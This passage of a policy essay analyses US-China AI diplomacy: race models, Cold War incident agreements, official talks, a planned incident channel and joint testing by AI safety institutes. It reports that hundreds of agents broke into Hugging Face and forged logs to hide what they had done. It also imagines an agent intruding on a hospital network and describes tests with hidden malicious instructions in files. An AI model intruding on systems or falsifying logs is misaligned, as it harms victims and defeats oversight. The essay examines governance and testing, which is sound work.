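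Knowing who is ahead can also make a bargain possible. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a model in which the leader gives the laggard some of its technology in return for leaving the race. The leader has reason to offer this only if its lead is large enough, and both sides would first have to agree on how large it is.

### When rivals can respond

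In all the race models so far, each side chooses only once, but real governments watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

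Secrecy does harm here because each firm's restraint depends on the threat that its rival will start racing if it cheats. Suppose both firms have agreed to match the pace of safety research, which is half that of an all-out race, and each keeps its new models hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterwards. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating, and beyond some length restraint breaks down.

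But visibility helps only when the danger from racing is in a middle range. If the danger is low, the firms race however well they can see each other, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. The researchers suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) distinguishes how quickly firms can observe each other from how much they trust each other. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however quickly each firm can see what the other does. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and a little more transparency can hurt. A firm that expects to find out quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and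 if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection removes this problem, because a firm that stops can count on its rival following almost immediately.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If both fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, and reassurance does not help. If both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone, the outcome depends on diplomatic trust and on how well they signal their intentions. Costly signals are most useful in the second case, but it is hard to tell from outside whether Washington and Beijing are in it.

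### An experiment on falling behind

All of this assumes that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

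The company that had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

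The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is fragile. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

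Rivals' behaviour was a better predictor of Unsafe choices. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Even this association was weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.057).

The experiment offers less evidence about the effect of telling a laggard the truth than the paper's title suggests, because every player could see both positions throughout. It compared players who were ahead with players who were behind, so it did not test the effect of learning one's position. The players were also risking a few pounds of their own, while a government that cuts corners endangers others too. If the pattern does carry over to governments, disclosure may lead a laggard to take more risks if it is further behind than it thought,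 and fewer if it had overestimated its rival's lead.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low, according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues. News that a rival is far ahead could therefore raise the danger between bitter enemies but lower it between milder rivals.

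If rivals do respond to each other's behaviour, disclosing how a government handles its models may be safer than disclosing what they can do. A government could show a rival that it tests its models thoroughly and delays the ones that fail, without revealing how capable its next model is.

### Intentions and capabilities

The effect of contact between governments therefore depends heavily on what the visitors learn. In the race with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40% if both sides know the facts. If the leader overestimates its rival's hostility, the chance rises to 70%, and learning the truth about the rival's intentions brings it back down. If the leader instead judges the hostility correctly but thinks its lead is 0.5, it takes full precautions, and the laggard, which knows the real gap, overtakes it with safety just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then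 30%, and learning the truth about the rival's capabilities would raise it to 40%. The leader would still want to know, since otherwise it loses the race, but everyone who lives with the risk is better off if it doesn't find out.

Accurate information about capabilities can also make a race less dangerous. A leader that thought its lead was only 0.1 would choose safety of 0.2, and learning the truth would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. But people arranging a visit don't know beforehand which kind of mistake it will correct.

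Hosts of a safety test cannot easily show visitors how careful the testers are without also revealing something about how strong the model is. Visitors might even learn that a method works. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more inclined to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, so a lagging state convinced of this by a visit might speed up even if it learned nothing about how far behind it is.

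While the United States and China have no agreement to limit the speed of AI development, it seems wiser for their officials to discuss how they decide to test, delay or release models than to compare how powerful their unreleased models are. If they did agree to slow down, they would need to share much more about capabilities, because neither could rely on the other's restraint without some knowledge of its unreleased models.

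## Regular talks between governments

Officials from rival governments must meet to compare how they test or hold back AI models, and they can learn things from regular meetings that they cannot learn from a summit. In the third week of November 2026, the United States and China held both a summit and a regular meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, where the presidents talked for an afternoon. Over the same days in Shanghai, the Chinese navy hosted American officers to review how both militaries had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air over the past year, and to choose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

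### What repetition adds

Only the presidents could have changed policy that week, but the officers in Shanghai were continuing talks the two militaries had last held in Hawaii in May. Officers who have met their counterparts several times know whom to call and may notice when a message is out of character.

Repeated talks also help officials understand each other's terms. American and Chinese officials mean different things by "AI safety", and discussing particular cases will probably expose this difference, which a joint statement can hide.

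Regular meetings also let each government compare the other's answers with those it gave at earlier meetings, which a one-off summit does not. Suppose Chinese officials explain every spring that developers must pass a certain test before releasing a model, and one spring they stop mentioning it. The Americans would have reason to suspect that the policy had changed, even though nobody had announced it.

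Scheduled meetings also make it easier to ask about a puzzling event, because requesting a special meeting would signal alarm. CNN published its account of the near-boarding of a Chinese ship two days before officials discussed AI in New York in September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that neither government's statements link the incident to the talks. If the incident did not come up, the Chinese side missed a good chance to ask how the mistake had happened.

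Since politeness proves little, much depends on whether officials ask questions that a hostile government would find awkward.

### Two Cold War precedents

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required a ship watching the other side's vessels to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge. Each navy normally had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so captains had to judge what distance was safe.

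The navies ran the agreement themselves. After an incident, they exchanged information through naval attachés. Officers also met once a year, usually alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the complaints each side had collected. They did little to publicise these meetings.

American accounts put the number of dangerous incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. It is hard to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. The navies kept most of their records secret, and each decided for itself what to count. Relations between the two countries were improving in 1972 for other reasons. The US Navy also shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to about 530 in 1980, which left fewer American ships to harass. But the Soviet fleet was operating further from home by then, which should have produced more encounters. Nobody can work out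 whether each encounter became safer without knowing how often the ships met.

The agreement also had limits. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about the law, and rules for avoiding accidents could not settle that disagreement.

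The 1963 hotline was for leaders. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages every hour. One of its clearest successes came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was an error, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flight for the start of an attack on Egypt, so President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

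The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, handle more routine messages. Each country staffs its centre day and night and sends notices in fixed formats, such as warnings of missile launches. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty that year, it stopped sending most of these notices but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Staff who handle ordinary messages every day know that the channel works and can recognise an unusual message.

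### The US-China talks so far

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before President Joe Biden left office, but on 16 November 2024 he and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

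Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea of official talks. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent said in May that talks were possible because the United States was in the lead, while Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, as Asia Times (2026) reported. If each government thinks the other agreed to talk out of weakness, both may expect concessions that the other will not make.

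People briefed on the plans told Reuters that China's delegation might be led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart on trade, or by Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policy on technology and AI, The Indian Express reported. Beijing chose He, who met Bessent in New York on 20 September. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. That description omits the earlier talks in Geneva. Different officials were now in charge on both sides, so they had to start again in building the record that makes regular talks useful.

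Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced that the two governments would resume the dialogue by November and set up an incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese spokesman said that Beijing was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

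Bessent said in his speech on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips the week of the summit. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's AI industry while leading the talks on AI safety. Chinese officials might find it hard to treat him as a partner in reducing risk, though he can at least speak for both policies.

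The two governments' public accounts of these meetings differ in what they include:

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Bessent focused on creating an incident channel | One sentence on AI at the end of a report on trade talks |
| Washington, late September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
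| Plans for November | Alerts, testing before release, and human control | Another exchange on risks and benefits, with no detailed agenda |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Preventing security risks, keeping AI under human control, and more cooperation |

The sentence from New York comes from China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two governments' statements on the Washington agreement and the November plans, including the names they use. The difference in names could matter because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI but usually has a narrower meaning. If the two sides ever write rules for "SI incidents", a Chinese official could reasonably think that they exclude ordinary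 chatbots and today's software agents.

The accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ more seriously. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as covering major military operations, which is much narrower. Xinhua's account of what Xi said, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only keeping AI under human control. The military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would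 have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The two governments could usefully discuss that question in regular talks.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

It is not clear whether the promised November session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, said the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of the session by 5 December.

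The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the AI session did not take place, because the Chinese report on New York contained little about AI. But *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (Anews, 2026) shows that China's Commerce Ministry described talks on farm trade the day after they ended on 24 November. An AI session three days later would have been natural to announce, especially with Trump and Xi due to meet again in December. The session may have been postponed, or officials may have held it quietly.

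### How a warning would travel

Neither government has published rules for the incident channel. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. A warning would have to pass through four steps, and important parts of each are unsettled.

1. The company notices the intrusion and tells its government. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The executive order that Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary framework, for cybersecurity reviews before release. Even a strict rule would miss incidents that a company has not noticed. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and forged logs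 to hide what they had done.
2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent in Chengdu only copied some files, Triolo's test would call for a warning but Chan's might not. The governments have published no threshold and have not said who decides when an incident meets it.
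3. A named office sends the notice. The governments have not named one. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be a plausible American choice, but China has no direct equivalent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that warnings about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, which would require something more like the old hotline.
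4. Beijing replies. It would at least need to confirm that it had received the notice, and it might describe what the hospital was seeing or ask the company to shut the agent down. Public statements do not cover any of this. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without them, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

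Even if every step worked, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the notice, since a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. A warning that arrived before the hospital had noticed anything would be more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own break-in. Details that Chinese engineers could check, such as the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses the agent had used, would also help.

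But those details could also reveal what an unreleased model can do, or which weakness in the hospital's software it had exploited. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it survives would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The risk reduction centres had an easier task, since a missile launch notice can consist mostly of a place and a time.

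In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri points out that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a start, but it would not oblige anyone to use them.

### Unofficial talks

Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks can continue when officials are not meeting, and some produce texts that officials could use. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, for example, published agreed definitions of some AI terms in 2024. It is much harder to establish whether such work changes what governments do.

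The best evidence from 2026 concerns Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. A source told Reuters that he sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. If that is right, his Track 2 contacts helped prepare the official agenda. However, this is a single anonymous account, and it does not show which proposals changed as a result. Officials on either side might also wonder whose interests a former Microsoft executive had in mind, since Reuters had reported that the company's relationship with Beijing was among the deepest of any foreign technology company in China.

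Other links are weaker. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd wrote that participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing had discussed AI guardrails, some weeks before the Washington summit. Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November, but the word is common enough that the meeting may have had nothing to do with his announcement. The evidence would be stronger if an official text adopted an unusual definition or procedure from an earlier unofficial paper, or if its drafters said where they had found the idea.

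People also move between these talks and government, which makes influence hard to trace because an official may have formed their views elsewhere.

### Objections

Some critics see talks like these as a substitute for action. KJZZ points out that Trump's November trip produced more agreements to continue discussions than concrete changes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. But he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure.

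In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials believe even dialogue for its own sake would help American national security. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that Washington learns from talks where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it is succeeding or failing. Without them, she argued, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

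This is a good answer to Americans who think that talking is a favour to Beijing. It would be much less reassuring to a Chinese official, who might reasonably decide to withhold information at the next meeting. It also assumes that learning about a rival's progress makes the United States safer, though in some of the race models such knowledge raises the risk of disaster. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University proposes, more modestly, that each country explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Both governments could gain from that conversation without having to reveal a weakness.

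Another objection is that regular talks give a government something to suspend in protest. The agreement behind the naval meeting in Shanghai dates from 1998, and China suspended meetings under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China's military also refused an American call in February 2023, and Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington uses the tactic too. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of a Chinese balloon over the United States.

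The harm from a suspension is hard to measure. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky encounters between Chinese and American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But that two-year period began almost a year before the suspension, so the loss of the talks cannot explain all of the encounters. The suspension was also little evidence of China's intentions at sea, since China was objecting to American policy on Taiwan.

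The AI dialogue looks especially exposed to disruption because it sits inside the trade consultations. The trade truce is due to end on 10 January 2027 unless the governments extend it, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. But both governments badly want to keep talking about trade, which may protect the AI talks as well. The incident channel would be safer if it were separate from the dialogue, with its own staff and a rule that it stays open when other meetings stop. The rule would not guarantee an answer, but a government that cut off accident warnings would harm itself as well as its rival.

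Nothing agreed so far is binding. Neither government has explained how it would carry out or monitor the agreement on military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did bind both navies, but no court or inspectors enforced it, and captains had their own reasons to follow rules that kept their ships from colliding. Warnings about escaped AI agents might work the same way, because both countries could be victims. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is different because a commander who thinks a faster machine would win a battle has a reason to break it, and talks alone could not detect the violation.

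Binding limits do not seem available at the moment. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, and in September China had joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from writing rules specifically for AI.

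## Technical exchanges between AI safety bodies

If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, as Bessent proposed, engineers will have to do most of the work. Engineers from friendly countries' institutes have exchanged such methods since 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders left out China. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but were not members at the network's launch, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

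Members of the network usually meet alongside a large research conference, as they did in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. Britain is coordinating the network this year. After the San Diego meeting, members published a list of points they agreed on. For example, they agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, including which information evaluators should share and which they should withhold.

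The network published its first formal guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on running existing tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It does not cover red teaming, tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks), tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or the interpretation of results. A worried government would most want to discuss these omitted subjects. The members plan to cover agents next.

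### Three institutes, one arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. Each institute tested the model, and their technical staff met every week. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise. One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Although strong models already answered these almost perfectly, the staff chose the test to find out whether three teams could get the same result.

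Teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States at first got different scores for the same model, at 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% respectively. All three had given the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit each had set on answer length and to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's working. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

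The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Out of 100, the American team got 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. No team had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. Scores obtained with heavily refined instructions come closer to the best a model can do, which matters when the concern is misuse by terrorists. Scores obtained with basic instructions may be a better guide to what an ordinary user will get.

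If American and Chinese testers had published those two reading scores without sharing their logs, each side could easily have concluded that the other was hiding something or was bad at testing.

### Nine languages and many markers

The third and largest joint test, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), dealt with agents. The paper names every member of the network except the United States as a participant, though half of the exercise used a version of a hacking test that CAISI, the US body, had written.

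Singapore led the half of the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Staff assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent would read, or ones that were easy to get wrong, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name. The tools were simulations, so the agents could do no real damage. The institutes translated the tasks and tools into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran two models through all the tasks and sent the transcripts to the other institutes, whose staff marked each one as a pass or a fail. Two more models marked the same transcripts. After feedback from an earlier round, the organisers kept the models' marks off the main marking sheet so that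 they would not influence the human markers.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, some pass rates had reached about 99%. Comparing the two exercises exaggerates how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it could not use the tools for a harmless task. The figures also come from a single run in each language, and three tasks can change a score by two percentage points.

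Canada's work on Farsi illustrates what a partner can add. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the model was probably just worse at carrying out the hidden instructions, not safer, as the scores alone would suggest. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

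Human markers also disagreed about what counted as harm. They were unsure whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, or whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave every transcript a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to decline to judge. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models used as markers disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases. The models were more lenient in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. No institute from China took part, so the exercise doesn't show whether Chinese officials would have agreed with the human markers or the models.

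Britain led the other half of the exercise, in which British, Australian and EU staff tested two models on hacking puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this error ruined four of the ten attempts at it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models would probably have worked around these faults, but a government that relied on the scores alone could have underestimated both models.

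According to the report's detailed analysis, raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The report's summary of key findings and the British summary both mistakenly swap the two models. Allies would treat this as an editing error and correct it, but a suspicious rival might wonder whether it was deliberate.

### Learning about aims, and the limits of friendly contact

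Colleagues who run the same test learn something about each other's priorities. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and some mentioned the mobile money service M-Pesa, which shows fairly clearly what worries Kenyan officials. Singapore published its original arithmetic score next to the corrected one, which suggests that its staff are willing to admit a mistake. The question about unblocking websites would be even more revealing if Chinese and American staff marked the transcripts together. China's AI rules largely concern content, so the two sides could find out in an afternoon where their ideas of "safety" differ.

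Testing a public model on school arithmetic would reveal little about whether either participating government meant to race ahead, because the test has no bearing on what a country plans to do with its unreleased models. Taking part is also easy, so a government's participation should hardly change anyone's mind about its intentions.

The network's record can't show whether rivals would gain from this kind of contact. Its members were mostly on good terms already, so their willingness to share logs may have resulted from trust rather than created it. They also had little reason to suspect one another when the scores disagreed. Working together has not removed every doubt, either. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a closed event at the British High Commission in Ottawa feared that the United States was not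 a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The speakers were anonymous and their fears may have been about American policy generally, but the United States is a founding member of the network.

Beijing appears to want a place in this work. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina, presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as a bid for "a seat at the table". One option is tiered membership, which could let China join work on public tests without access to anything more sensitive. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, discusses both a tiered network and the possible inclusion of China. Another option is to work through the United Nations, Beijing's preferred main channel for AI governance. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance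 Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established by resolution.

American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for Americans working on AI safety. Most American safety research, though, has no foreign co-author.

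### What rivals could safely share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for areas of AI safety that might be as suitable for cooperation.

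Technical exchanges between AI safety bodies could pose four dangers. Joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, as happened when developers began training models on human ratings, which made the models both better behaved and more useful. It could help a rival in particular, which matters most to whichever country is ahead. It could expose secrets from other fields, since estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. A partner could also abuse its access, for example by planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in software that both sides use.

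The study weighs four areas of work against these dangers:

| Area | Where cooperation looks safer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking only claims whose content both sides already know | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; one side plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols and good practice | Writing down what both sides already know | A state bends the standard to suit its own companies |
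| Shared infrastructure | High-level testing software | Partners misuse shared computing power or tamper with the tools |
| Evaluations | Harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers | Techniques for getting the most out of a model help the rival; tests of cyberattack skills reveal secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't think rivals should avoid the harder areas. The network spends most of its time on evaluations, but the pilot supports this ranking. Sharing code and transcripts reconciled the arithmetic scores, and better instructions raised scores on the reading test by more than nine points. The phrase "think step by step" improved models' performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products.

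The study bases its ranking on argument rather than a record of past leaks, and it does not weigh the benefits of each area. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have added a fifth danger, that joint protocols would hold back the country that is behind and so preserve the leader's advantage. Chinese officials have a similar suspicion about American proposals to slow down.

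*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes, which have the best access to leading developers, could share with allies. For each kind of information, it asks whether the material contains a company's secrets or is otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build or misuse a powerful model. Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, software for testing, and definitions of an AI incident raise neither concern, so Thurnherr would share them by default. Thurnherr recommends case-by-case decisions on detailed testing methods, forecasts and the results of tests on released models. The institutes would normally withhold results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, though they might share some of these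 with a close ally. Britain and the United States have already tested an OpenAI model together before its release, and their 2024 memorandum also provides for staff exchanges.

Thurnherr calls such openness a possible "confidence building measure" and explains why institutes hesitate. Companies give them access largely by choice, and a company might withdraw it if its secrets reached nine other governments. Too much sharing could also leave every institute using the same methods and making the same mistakes. Singapore's error in the arithmetic test was discovered only because two other teams had done the work separately.

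Both papers regard incident definitions as fairly safe to discuss, and the proposed US-China channel lacks them. Officials could work through invented cases, such as an escaped AI agent in a hospital network, and agree on which deserve a warning. Reporting real incidents is harder because the reports may describe weaknesses that attackers could use.

### Copied models and blocked access

Two disputes in 2026 made American officials warier of any technical contact with China. In the first, American agencies said in September that six Chinese firms had copied US models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. China has denied it. In the second, foreign nationals lost access in June to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington,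 describes export controls on these models as a case of the administration deeming a model unsafe for release, and complains that the government's secrecy about its evaluations leaves people guessing at the real reasons for its decisions. If Americans have to guess, so do Chinese officials, and many will assume that the motive was to keep China behind.

These disputes rule out some kinds of exchange. The logs that the three institutes swapped in 2024 came from a model that anyone could download, so sharing them revealed no secrets. Logs of a leading American model solving difficult hacking tasks would be excellent material for distillation, and Washington will not give them to Beijing. The same concern rules out joint testing of closed models. Restrictions based on nationality can also hinder work with allies, because they apply to British and Japanese testers as much as to Chinese ones unless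 officials write in an exemption.

Concerns about distillation are a much weaker argument against discussing methods. Distillation requires a model's answers, which a conversation about test design doesn't provide. The network's guidance and Inspect, the British institute's testing software, are already public, so Chinese engineers can use both, and an American who explained them in person would reveal very little. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities are an exception, because a rival could use them to improve its own models.

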